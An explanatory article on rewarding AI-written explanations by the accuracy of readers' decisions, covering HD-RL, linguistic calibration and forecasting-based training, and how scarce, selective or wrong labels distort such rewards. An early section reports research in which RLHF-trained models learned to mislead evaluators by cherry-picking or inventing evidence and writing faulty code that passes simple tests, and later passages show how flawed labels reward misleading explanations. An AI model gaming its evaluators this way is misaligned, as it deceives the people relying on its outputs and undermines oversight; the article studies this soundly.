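# Rewarding AI explanations by the accuracy of their recipients when right answers are scarce

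## What does it mean to reward an explanation by the decisions it leads to?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers, and people rely on those reasons when deciding whether to accept a diagnosis or a piece of code. Developers shape how a model writes through reinforcement learning. The model produces a text, a procedure assigns it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The model therefore produces more of whatever the procedure measures, including things nobody meant to measure.

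One way to reward an explanation is by the decision its reader makes. The reward is high if the reader decides correctly and low otherwise, however clear or pleasant the explanation was to read. This is hard to dispute as an account of what explanations are for, but it requires someone to know the correct decision, which can be difficult.

### The decision problem

The notation comes from statistical decision theory. A case *x* might be a short post from an internet forum. The true state *y* is a fact about the case that matters but that the recipient doesn't know, here whether a person or an AI wrote the post. A model reads *x* and writes an explanation *e*. The recipient, a person or another model, reads *x* and *e* and takes an action *a*, here answering "human" or "AI". A utility function *U*(*a*, *y*) scores the result, and the simplest one gives 1 when the action matches the state and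 0 when it doesn't.

Recipients differ from one another, so the action is a matter of probability. Write *P*(*a* | *x*, *e*) for the share of recipients who would choose *a* after reading *e*. The training should then maximise the average, over cases and over the explanations the model writes, of

Σₐ *P*(*a* | *x*, *e*) · *U*(*a*, *y*)

With the match-or-miss utility this sum collapses to something very plain, the probability that the recipient gets the case right.

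In practice, the scorer uses a label, the answer it treats as correct, which may differ from *y*. A reward for an explanation is outcome-grounded if it depends on whether the recipient's decision matches the label.

### Rewarding approval, or the model's own accuracy

Most training rewards models for something other than the decisions their explanations lead to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward, so the first model is rewarded for approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects people's judgment. They trained small language models to choose and defend answers to questions about long passages, and to solve programming problems. Then they paid evaluators to judge whether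 the outputs were right, giving them three minutes for a passage and ten for a program.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training against a reward model built for that task. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests evaluators tend to run. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how people measure it, without doing the task better. The models were weak by current standards and the evaluators were hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either condition.

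The explanations people rate highest can also lead to the most accurate decisions. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model got the best ratings and produced the most accurate decisions, 72.5% against 48.5% for people who saw only the model's prediction. But the model had not been trained on those ratings. Once the rating becomes the reward, training favours any text that scores well, even if it leads readers to worse decisions. Persuasive text could plausibly earn high ratings without improving decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of varying persuasiveness made people follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate on average.

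Another common approach rewards the model when its own answer is right, without involving a reader. This produces good answers, but they aren't always legible. According to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), training on correctness alone produced solutions that people short of time found difficult to evaluate. Training the model to write solutions that smaller models could check made them easier for people to judge too, but lost some accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the finished solution into a checkable form. It reports more legible text with no loss of accuracy, but leaves measurement with human readers to future work. With either method, a checkable solution helps readers who are able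 to check it.

### HD-RL, step by step

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) include the reader's decision in the reward. They tried this method, HD-RL, on telling AI-written posts from human ones.

The researchers began with 10,000 Reddit posts from before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and kept 2,260 English ones of 50 to 250 words. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a summary and then a new post of the same length from that summary. That made 4,520 posts, half of them written by people. The researchers set aside 60% for studying how people decide, 25% for training the explanation model and 15% for the final test, always keeping each post and its AI version in the same set.

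To get explanations to show people, the researchers then had three commercial models write hints for each post. Each set had two to six lines, all beginning with "Look for", and the researchers kept the two least similar sets. The hints could not include a verdict, because people who see one tend to anchor on it.

Posts and hints then went up on a public research website. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, and the site told them the right answer after each one. Even with hints from strong models, they were correct 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had flipped a coin. They leaned towards answering "human", which made them right on 61.2% of the human posts and only 41.2% of the AI posts.

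The 21,263 decisions were used to fit a decision simulator, a model that predicts how recipients will decide after a given explanation. A simulator is needed because reinforcement learning tries too many explanations to recruit new volunteers for each one. This one averages the outputs of five small neural networks built on top of a frozen language model (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6). Given a post and a set of hints, it returns the probability that a reader will answer "AI". On posts that were not in its training data, it predicted individual decisions correctly 71.0% of the time, close to the 72.9% that Shu and colleagues estimate as the ceiling for any predictor that doesn't know who is answering. A version given only the post reached 60.8%, so the hints account for a good part of readers' decisions.

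The researchers kept the simulator frozen while they trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. The model wrote eight candidate hints for every post in the second batch. The simulator scored each one, and the training algorithm pushed the model towards candidates that scored above their group's average and away from those below it. Two penalties discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point and from writing long answers.

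### Where the label enters

Each candidate's reward is

max(1 + log *q*, −5)

where log is the natural logarithm and *q* is the simulator's probability that a reader decides *correctly*. The simulator cannot supply that last word. The procedure that fits it compares its predictions with what people chose and leaves out whether they were right. It knows how readers will behave, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a human or a machine wrote the post. To turn the predicted behaviour into a reward, the researchers have to look up the label.

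Suppose the simulator gives an 80% chance that readers will answer "AI" after seeing a certain set of hints. If the label is AI, then *q* = 0.8 and the reward is 1 + log 0.8, or about 0.78. If the label is human, then *q* = 0.2 and the reward is 1 + log 0.2, or about −0.61. Only the label differs between the two calculations, so a mistaken label would reward the model for misleading people.

Because of the logarithm, the reward changes more when few readers are correct. Raising readers' accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 0.12, while lowering it from 20% to 10% subtracts 0.69, so hints that mislead nearly everyone are penalized most. The floor of −5 applies only when *q* drops below about a quarter of one percent, and it keeps a few wild predictions by the simulator from dominating the training. The 1 has little effect, because training compares each candidate with its own group of eight, and adding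 a constant to all of them only shifts where the floor applies.

### What the experiment found

For the final test, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to hints from one of four models, all trained from the same Qwen model but with different rewards. The first was trained with HD-RL. The second learned from an AI judge's preferences between pairs of hints, a form of reward for approval. The third was rewarded for getting the human-or-AI verdict right itself. The fourth was also trained with HD-RL, but its simulator had learned from 21,263 decisions made by a language model standing in for the volunteers. Participants made 7,455 decisions on 678 posts that were not used in training. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for each post's difficulty and each person's skill.

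| What the training rewarded | Readers correct, all posts | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted decisions of people (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted decisions of a simulated public | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preference | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 points, and its lead was widest on AI posts, where every other group did worse than guessing. In the row for the model's own verdict, the hints didn't pass the model's accuracy on to readers. The model could tell AI posts from human ones 85.7% of the time on test posts, but people reading its hints were right only 54.6% of the time.

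The AI judge failed because, even when the post was AI-written, it preferred hints that pointed to signs of human authorship in more than 83% of cases. Such hints apparently look like good analysis. The simulated public failed because the language model playing the volunteers was right 76.4% of the time, so it was a poor guide to which hints would help people whose accuracy starts near 50%.

The study shows that, among four ways of training the same model, rewarding the predicted decisions of real people worked best by a clear margin. The rise from 51.3% to 63.7% is not a controlled result, because the 51.3% came from the collection phase, which used different posts and hints from different models. The study also doesn't show how people would have done unaided, since every group in the final test received hints.

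The model that writes the hints never sees the label. To earn a high reward, it has to judge who wrote the post and choose words that move readers towards that judgement, though the format stops it from stating the judgement outright. A hint about "neatly balanced" phrasing suggests a machine, and one about informal, emotive language suggests a person. In the collection phase, people judging AI posts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested AI and 37.3% when they suggested a person. Shu and colleagues note that this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, but it is consistent with readers following a disguised verdict at least as much as they learn to see the evidence. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so somebody who wanted readers to understand the case would need to measure that separately.

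### Why labels were cheap here

Shu and colleagues could label posts as human or AI with no extra work. Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release were almost certainly written by humans, apart from the occasional bot, and the researchers had the AI posts written for the study. The demanding part was collecting four months of human decisions.

The volunteers could hardly tell the two kinds of post apart, but this didn't matter, because an outcome-grounded reward only requires that someone know the answers for the cases used in training. The recipient doesn't have to be able to check them. After training, the model can write hints for posts whose origin nobody knows. Researchers deliberately use a similar gap between recipients who can't verify an answer and other people who can in "sandwiching" experiments, where non-experts working with a model try to match the judgment of experts.

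### Rewarding a reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a direct precursor of HD-RL. Band, Li and colleagues were concerned about models that state falsehoods with complete confidence, and they proposed text that conveys how sure the reader should be, with phrases like "I estimate a 30% chance". They define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its output can make calibrated forecasts, so that answers they give a 40% probability are right about 40% of the time.

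The set-up is parallel to the one above. A model writes a paragraph *z* in response to an open-ended request. Later the reader faces a question *x* on the same topic and gives a forecast *f*(*x*, *z*), a probability distribution over the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the correct answer *y*. As before, the label is used at the last step, to compute the reward.

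Band and colleagues chose the logarithm because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% averages a log score of about −0.61, the highest possible. Saying 50% averages −0.69, and saying 90% averages −0.76 because the log score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

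Training had two stages. First, the researchers sampled many answers from the base model, Llama 2 7B, and had a stronger model merge them into a single paragraph whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the log score of forecasts made by a surrogate reader. This reader was a pair of models trained to imitate a language model reading the paragraphs. The labels were the answers in TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions.

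People then read the results and made their own forecasts, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. The comparison model had also trained on TriviaQA answers, but only for factual accuracy, without regard to confidence. Readers of the two models were about equally accurate, at 59.6% for the comparison model and 60.1% for the calibrated one. Their calibration error, the average gap between how confident they were and how often they were right, was 0.404 with the comparison model and 0.116 with the calibrated one. So the reward added almost nothing to the small model's knowledge, but it made readers much better at knowing when to doubt the model. The calibrated model did less well outside trivia. With simulated readers, its calibration error was 0.108 on TriviaQA and 0.342 on expert-written biomedical questions, though the comparison model did far worse on the biomedical questions,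 at 0.620.

The logarithm plays a different part in HD-RL, where it may lower accuracy. In Band and colleagues' design, a reader states a probability, and the log score makes an honest probability the best one to induce. In HD-RL, readers have to choose an answer, and *q* is the share who choose correctly. Suppose the hint-writing model, judging from a post alone, can be only 70% sure that a machine wrote it, and its hints can steer any fraction of readers. The average log reward is then highest when 70% of readers answer "AI", for the same reason that 70% was the best forecast above. Readers will then be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A reward equal to *q* itself would be highest when all of them answer "AI", and they would be right 70% of the time. Shu and colleagues justify the logarithm by pointing out that it ranks the candidates for a given post in the same order as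 *q* does. That is true once the label is fixed, but the model has to write its hints without knowing the label. They list a comparison with the plain reward as future work, and switching to that reward could add a few points of accuracy.

### What an explanation is worth

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), which Shu and colleagues name as a direct precedent for HD-RL, trains a language model to pick out facts in a document, such as findings in a radiology report, that an existing recommendation has missed. The reward is how much those facts would improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker, who draws the best possible conclusion from them and the recommendation. This method doesn't require a simulator of human readers, but it still requires labels, because the value of a decision depends on the true state of the case.

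In a test with 232 people who judged whether conversations were toxic, the extracted facts brought accuracy to 60.9%, against 49.8% for people who had none. Showing people a strong model's direct prediction gave 48.2%, even though the prediction carried more information. (The correct answer here was the majority vote of a larger pool of annotators, a rather soft kind of truth.)

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) had already worked out the general theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, and two of them also worked on HD-RL and ComplLLM. They treat an explanation as a signal whose value is the improvement in decisions that it makes possible. If an explanation is computed from the case and the model's prediction, and the decision-maker already has both, then an ideal reasoner gains nothing from it. Offering such an explanation therefore assumes that the recipient falls short of the ideal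 and will miss something without help. This is why HD-RL needed human decisions, because the value of a hint depends on the particular ways people fail, and a language model that fails differently can't stand in for them.

The framework separates the possible gain from the gain people actually achieve. The theoretic value is the gap in score between an ideal reasoner who has the full case and one who knows only the base rates. The human-complementary value is the part of the available gain that people don't achieve when they decide unaided. The behavioral value, which an experiment measures, is the difference in average score between people who get the explanation and people who don't. HD-RL's final test does not measure it because the test had no group without hints.

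Such a control group is not quite enough either, because an explanation can improve decisions for reasons that have little to do with what it says, perhaps by making people read more slowly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an older study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model had raised accuracy by about 10 points, and highlighting random words had raised it by about 7. In a second study, on judging the sentiment of product reviews, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than two points. The framework could have predicted this, since the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used.

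The account requires that the person be uncertain about the state when they decide and that a ground-truth state can be defined. Both conditions hold trivially for an AI-written post. But a state that can be defined may never be observed, as in the account's own medical example, where a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. If the biopsy goes ahead, the physician learns whether the disease is present, and the decision scores 1 or 0. If it doesn't, nobody finds out, and the utility function assigns a fixed middling value. A training reward built on that function would give an explanation the same reward whether it led the physician to skip a needless biopsy or one that would have found a cancer.

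## In what ways can the right answer be missing?

When a physician decides whether to do a biopsy, or an insurer decides how much cover to buy for the hurricane season, neither knows the right answer. An insurer that buys too little will find out by December, but a physician who skips the biopsy may never find out whether that was a mistake. The right answer can be missing in five ways, which matter for training because they differ in what, if anything, would make the answer available.

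In the insurer's case, the right answer arrives late. Whether storms come doesn't depend on what the company bought, so a trainer could score explanations of the risk at the end of the season. The problem is the delay, which can be severe for forecasts about distant events.

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees the outcome of only the option they choose. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out how that person would have behaved after release, however long they wait. Spending money can help only if courts agree in advance to release some people they would otherwise have detained, and many would refuse.

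A hospital choosing patients for a programme of extra care wants to know who needs it most, but its records show how much each patient's treatment cost. Cost is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. The hospital could pay for a better measure, such as a thorough examination of every patient, but even that would be imperfect because no instrument measures need directly.

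A moderator who asks ten colleagues whether a comment is toxic may find that six say yes and four say no. If the four were careless, more time and clearer instructions would lead them to agree with the six. If they have a different idea of what counts as abuse, asking a thousand colleagues would only measure the split more precisely. Doctors also disagree for both reasons.

Finally, a company may have to decide whether to install a program of several million lines after an AI reviewer reports that it has no hidden backdoor. Suppose that no engineer can follow the review and no tool can confirm it. Someone might later find a backdoor and prove the review wrong, but years without finding one wouldn't prove it right. Nobody can confirm the review until people or their tools improve, and waiting alone doesn't improve them.

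### The outcome people care about and the outcome on record

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a causal framework for several of these problems. It covers predictive models that help people make decisions, such as risk scores, and excludes generative models. But an outcome-grounded reward uses the same sort of label as the predictive models, so it has the same faults.

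The framework distinguishes the target outcome *Y*\*, which the decision-maker cares about but nobody observes directly, from the recorded proxy *Y*. A person makes the decision *D*, either alone or using a model. The model uses recorded facts *X*, while the person may also know unrecorded facts *Z*, such as how a caller sounded to a social worker on the phone.

In many settings the decision also changes the outcomes. For example, enrolling a patient in the hospital's programme may improve the patient's health but raise the cost of treating them, so the target gets better while the proxy gets worse. In other settings the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when someone judges whether a human or an AI wrote a Reddit post.

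If the decision has no effect on the outcome, only one of the framework's five biases can arise. Guerdan and colleagues call it outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between *Y*\* and *Y*. If the decision does have an effect, four more become possible:

- Intervention effects: past decisions altered the very outcomes that the data record, as when tutoring rescues a student who was going to fail.
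- Selective labels: the outcome appears only for cases in which somebody took a particular decision, as with bail.
- Selection bias: the people who received that decision differ systematically from those who didn't, so the data cover some groups much better than others.
- Confounding: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

The five biases, which they call target variable bias, don't match the five kinds of missing answer one for one. Four of the biases concern how decisions affect the data, and an answer that is merely late isn't a bias.

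Measurement error is hard to detect because a developer can test predictions of *Y* on cases held back from training, but has no values of *Y*\* to test the proxy against. Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking a model trained on one proxy against other proxies that should vary with the target, which in child welfare might include repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital visits. They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child-abuse hotlines, in which one imagines that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. The test also applies to explanations: if every reader of an explanation matched the label every time, the hospital's staff would choose the patients who were going to cost the most. Guerdan and colleagues cite a study in which a similarly poor choice of label led to racial disparities in access to care.

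They also looked at how often researchers had studied such problems in experiments with people. From an earlier survey of more than a hundred experiments, they kept those in which people made decisions with the help of a predictive model, then added newer ones, for a total of 72. In 66 of these, the experimenters treated the proxy as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and chose a task in which the decision couldn't affect the outcome. In one of the 66, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. The other six experiments covered house prices, toxic comments, hiring and court decisions. No experiment varied whether the decision changed the outcome, and none combined several biases.

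The review covers work only up to early 2023, but the HD-RL experiment has the same design as the 66 it covers. That design was a sensible way to test whether the method works at all, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when a reader has good reason to depart from the label. For example, a judge might release a moderately risky defendant because the person would lose a job and a home in jail. If the label records only re-arrest, the judge's decision may count as an error, and so may the explanation that helped the judge see the trade-off.

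### What a detained defendant would have done

Bail decisions show how selective labels damage a reward for explanations. Suppose a court released 60 of 100 defendants whose files look alike and detained the other 40. Of those released, 12 committed a new offence before trial and 48 did not. A decision is correct if it releases someone who would not offend or detains someone who would. The court was then right about 48 + *m* people, where *m* is the unknown number of the 40 detainees who would have offended if released.

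If a new set of explanations led judges to release all 100, the judges would be right about 48 + (40 − *m*), or 88 − *m*, of them. That is better than the court's decisions if *m* is below 20 and worse if it is above 20. The archive shows only that *m* is between 0 and 40, so a trainer can't even tell whether the new explanations or the court's decisions deserve the higher reward.

Explanations that lead judges to detain people whom the court released are easy to score. If one set would lead judges to detain 10 of the 60 people released, and 8 of those 10 went on to offend, the set corrects eight decisions and makes two correct ones wrong, whatever *m* is. An archive of past decisions can therefore teach a model to correct mistaken releases, but it contains no evidence about mistaken detentions. A trainer who assumes that the court was right to detain all 40 will reward explanations that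 lead judges to repeat those detentions.

A gentler assumption is that the labels are "missing at random", meaning that among defendants with the same file, the court's choice carries no further information about how they would behave. The 40 would then offend at the same 20% rate as the 60, *m* would be 8, and releasing everyone would be right 80 times, compared with the court's 56. But judges hear things that aren't in the file. If they make any use of them, the detained are riskier than released people with the same file, and *m* is above 8 by an unknown amount.

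Scoring explanations live, on real decisions, would avoid the problem in principle. A release would score 1 if the person doesn't offend and 0 if they do. Every detention would score the same fixed value, since nobody will see what it prevented. A fixed value of 0 would push explanations towards releasing everyone, and a value of 1 towards detaining everyone. A value of one half would rank explanations correctly, though the gaps between them would be half their true size. If we knew what detained people would have done, releasing a harmless person would score 1 more than detaining them, and releasing a dangerous person would score 1 less. With the fixed value of one half, these differences would be a half more and a half less.

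Likewise, the middling score for a skipped biopsy can still rank explanations correctly over many cases. But somebody has to carry out the decisions. A simulator like the one in HD-RL could predict whether judges would release a defendant, but the trainer still wouldn't know what the defendant did next.

An explanation can lose reward for prompting an intervention that works. Suppose an explanation persuades a child-welfare screener to send a caseworker, and the family gets help that keeps the child from harm. If the label records only whether harm occurred, the screener's decision counts as a false alarm and the explanation loses reward. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that risk models evaluated this way underestimate the danger for high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

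Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how much data with missing labels can show about algorithms that make the decision themselves, and about the trade-off between accuracy for two groups of people and fairness between them. If labels are missing at random, and every kind of person has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals the outcome, the data determine the best achievable trade-offs exactly. Without any assumption about who gets a label, the data determine only a range, as with *m* between 0 and 40.

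Sometimes a range is enough to show that one algorithm is better than another. For one common pair of measures, Liu and colleagues give a test of whether any possible set of missing labels could make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none could, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Detaining the 10 defendants in the example above is a crude version of this, since the improvement doesn't depend on *m*. A trainer could in principle base the reward only on comparisons whose result doesn't depend on the missing labels. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their methods to real data, and nobody knows how many useful comparisons would remain in a field like bail.

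### What wrong labels do to the reward

Even when every case has a label, some of the labels may be wrong. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that a fraction *k* of the labels are wrong at random, and that an explanation leads readers to the truly correct answer with probability *q*. The reward is 1 when the reader's decision matches the label. A match happens when the reader and the label are both right, with probability (1 − *k*)*q*, or both wrong, with probability *k*(1 − *q*). The expected reward is the sum:

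(1 − *k*)*q* + *k*(1 − *q*) = *k* + (1 − 2*k*)*q*

If every label is correct, an explanation's average reward is *q*, the share of readers it leads to the truth. If 10% of labels are wrong, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so an explanation that leads 70% of readers to the truth averages 0.66 and one that leads 50% there averages 0.50. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but the better explanation still gets the higher average reward.

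The number of decisions a trainer needs to tell two explanations apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them. At *k* = 0.1 the trainer needs about 1.6 times as many decisions as at *k* = 0. At *k* = 0.4 the gap is 0.04 and the trainer needs about 25 times as many. At *k* = 0.5 the labels are random and no amount of data helps.

Wrong labels distort the logarithmic reward in HD-RL more. If a fraction *k* of the labels are wrong and a fraction *q* of readers reach the truth, the expected reward, ignoring the constant and the floor, is (1 − *k*) log *q* + *k* log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1 − *k*. So if 10% of the labels are wrong and the model can't tell which, its expected reward is highest when 90% of readers reach the truth, even if it could have convinced 99%. This hardly affected Shu and colleagues, who knew the origin of their posts almost perfectly,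 but it would matter for anyone using the same reward with labels from a committee.

Label errors are harder to handle when they are concentrated in one kind of case than when they are random. When more than half the labels are wrong (*k* > 0.5), the factor (1 − 2*k*) is negative, and explanations that mislead more readers earn more. Few people would knowingly use such labels, but a low overall error rate can hide a group of cases where most labels are wrong. Suppose annotators judge 100 comments for abuse, and 10 of the comments are friendly teasing in a dialect none of the annotators speaks. They wrongly label these 10 as abusive and label the other 90 correctly, so the overall error rate is only 10%. A model whose explanations always lead readers to the truth matches 90 labels. A model that has learned to recognise the dialect, and argues that such comments are abusive, matches all 100,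 so training favours it.

Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake either, if the test labels came from the same annotators. The misleading model would score 100% and the truthful one 90%. To notice, somebody would have to know to get labels from people who know the dialect. Readers who share the annotators' blind spot make the problem worse, because they are easier to persuade.

### When expert opinion is the only label

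The moderators' mistake could at least be discovered, because other people knew the dialect. In some fields, the best available check on expert opinion is more expert opinion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such field, the screening of new ideas, with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. They drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 entered in a 2024 challenge on fair access to health care. The 228 screeners were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, mostly reviewers and staff, and 156 students. Each had about two and a half minutes per submission to pass or fail it.

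Every screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The organisers regarded three of the five criteria in the rules as objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and the other two as matters of judgment, including whether the submission was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

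Unaided screeners agreed with the AI's verdicts 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% among those who saw a bare recommendation and 75% among those who also saw a rationale. The rationale added nothing to the effect of the recommendation when the AI rejected a submission on objective grounds. But when the AI rejected one on subjective grounds, a bare recommendation made screeners 20 percentage points more likely to reject it too, and a recommendation with a rationale made them 32 points more likely. The AI swayed the MIT Solve group about as much as the students.

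Whether those extra rejections were mistakes depends on whom one asks. The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with the opinions of experts, of whom there were four according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. The published accounts agree that rationales did no better than bare recommendations, but disagree about whether they were better than no AI at all. In the early text, the group with bare recommendations chose better submissions than both other groups. The conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), which describes a later version, says that bare recommendations improved decisions, while rationales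 did not and led screeners to reject many more ideas that the experts wanted to advance. MIT Solve reports that AI help brought screeners closer to the experts, especially novices.

Changes in how the researchers scored quality may explain the differences, and a result based on 48 submissions and a handful of experts could easily be sensitive to such changes. No outcome can settle the question, because rejected teams don't get the competition's money and support and nobody sees what they would have done with them. Lane and colleagues add that the quality of creative work is often difficult to measure even after someone has put the idea into practice. The right answer here is disputed, selective and late, and a "wrongly rejected" idea is one that the panel liked.

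A trainer could still use the panel's verdicts as labels and reward rationales that lead screeners to agree with them. That would probably be harmless on objective criteria, but on matters of taste it would teach the model to reproduce the judgment of about four people, including whatever they tend to miss. The panel did have the advantage of being evidently less severe than the AI, whose recommendations GPT-4 based partly on examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. The panel's verdicts could therefore expose rejections that labels drawn from those decisions might have counted as correct. But if the experts also undervalued a certain kind of unconventional idea, *k* would be above 0.5 for those submissions, and the best-rewarded rationales would be those that persuaded screeners to reject them.

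## Can training wait for the outcome, as in forecasting?

Experts can disagree indefinitely about whether a rejected idea deserved a chance, but a question about the future, such as whether a hurricane will hit Florida before December, has a date by which events settle it. Forecasters call this settling the question's resolution, and they use the same word for the rule that determines what counts as a yes. To reward a forecast based on the outcome, a trainer can wait for the resolution and then compute the reward.

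Researchers have trained language models this way, and the models' forecasts improved. So far, though, they have rewarded the model for its own forecasts, not for those of a reader who sees its explanations. The training already requires thousands of questions that resolve soon and clearly, and adding a reader makes it much more expensive.

### Events that have already happened

Training can avoid the wait by using events that are already over and hiding their outcomes from the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Foresight Learning. It collects dated news articles up to a cutoff date, say 1 October 2024. From these articles, an automated pipeline writes a yes-or-no question that later events should settle, such as whether two companies will complete a merger by the end of the month. The model in training, a 32-billion-parameter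 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, receives the question and articles from before the cutoff, reasons about them, and gives a probability.

A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searches later news and decides whether the event happened. This model, which Turtel and colleagues call the resolver, isn't given the forecasts and doesn't change during training, so the forecasting model can't influence its verdicts. The researchers discard any question the resolver can't settle with high confidence.

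The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, the same proper scoring rule that Band and colleagues used for trivia. The model makes four forecasts for every question, and training favours those that score above the group's average, as in HD-RL. This is a crude guide on any single question. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the four forecasts are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores highest, and if it doesn't, 0.5 does. The correct forecast, 0.7, scores highest only on average over many questions.

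Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen on 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested it on later ones. The tests included 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the Metaculus questions, training improved Qwen's score from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A Qwen model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. The trained model's calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

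Part of the gain may come from something other than forecasting skill in the usual sense. A model that starts out overconfident can improve a lot just by learning to hedge. Training also gave the model seven months of outcomes that the untrained model had never seen. A forecaster in February 2025 could fairly know those outcomes, but they would help with that year's questions even if the model had become no better at weighing evidence. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that a trainer can improve forecasts without paying anybody to label data, at least over the study's horizons of days to several weeks.

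### Waiting one day at a time

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. At eight each evening, the system gives the model about 500 questions on events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole record, including the searches. At half past eight the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, assigns each record a reward and uses the records to update the model. The reward is the negative Brier score.

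Han and colleagues trained three small open models like this for eight days, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration all improved. The live set-up has an advantage over Foresight Learning because the model learns to find evidence as well as weigh it. But the system doesn't block prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the crowd's probability. It may therefore partly reward the model for looking up the price.

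Even a one-day wait loses many questions. Over five days of checking, an average of 36% had no retrievable answer at the appointed time, and the researchers dropped them. Some websites were slow to update, and organisers had postponed or cancelled some events. If postponed events make up much of that 36%, the model trains mostly on events that happen on schedule and gets little reward for expecting delays.

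Han and colleagues name longer delays as an open problem. If events took a month to resolve and the model kept updating daily, each reward would be for a forecast made by a version of the model thirty updates old. Avoiding this would mean leaving the model unchanged for the month.

### What changes when a person makes the forecast

Suppose the model writes an explanation, a person reads it and gives a probability, and the trainer scores the person's forecast. Neither Foresight Learning nor FutureWorld does this, and no published study seems to have done it with real events, so the difficulties below come from reasoning rather than experiments.

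Whether the merger went through is a fact about the case, so the same label can be used to score any number of explanations. But a person's decision is a response to one explanation, and a different explanation might have led to a different forecast. Explanations change constantly during training, so the trainer has to keep collecting new decisions. One pass through Turtel and colleagues' questions, with four attempts at each, produces 20,480 forecasts. If each were an explanation read by one person, the trainer would need 20,480 human decisions. Shu and colleagues needed four months to collect about that many, for questions that already had answers.

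People also can't forget the news. In 2026, a model whose training data stop in mid-2024 can still forecast the 2024 American election without knowing the result, but almost no human reader can. Band and colleagues asked their readers to set aside what they already knew, which is reasonable for trivia but unrealistic for who became president. A trainer could use only events that few people followed, but then the model would never learn to explain a subject to readers who already have opinions about it.

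The trainer could instead copy FutureWorld, collecting people's forecasts before the outcome and filling in the reward afterwards. New readers can respond to new explanations of a question until it resolves, but after that it can't be used in experiments with people who have heard the result. If questions take five weeks to resolve and each round of training waits for the one before, the model gets about ten rounds a year.

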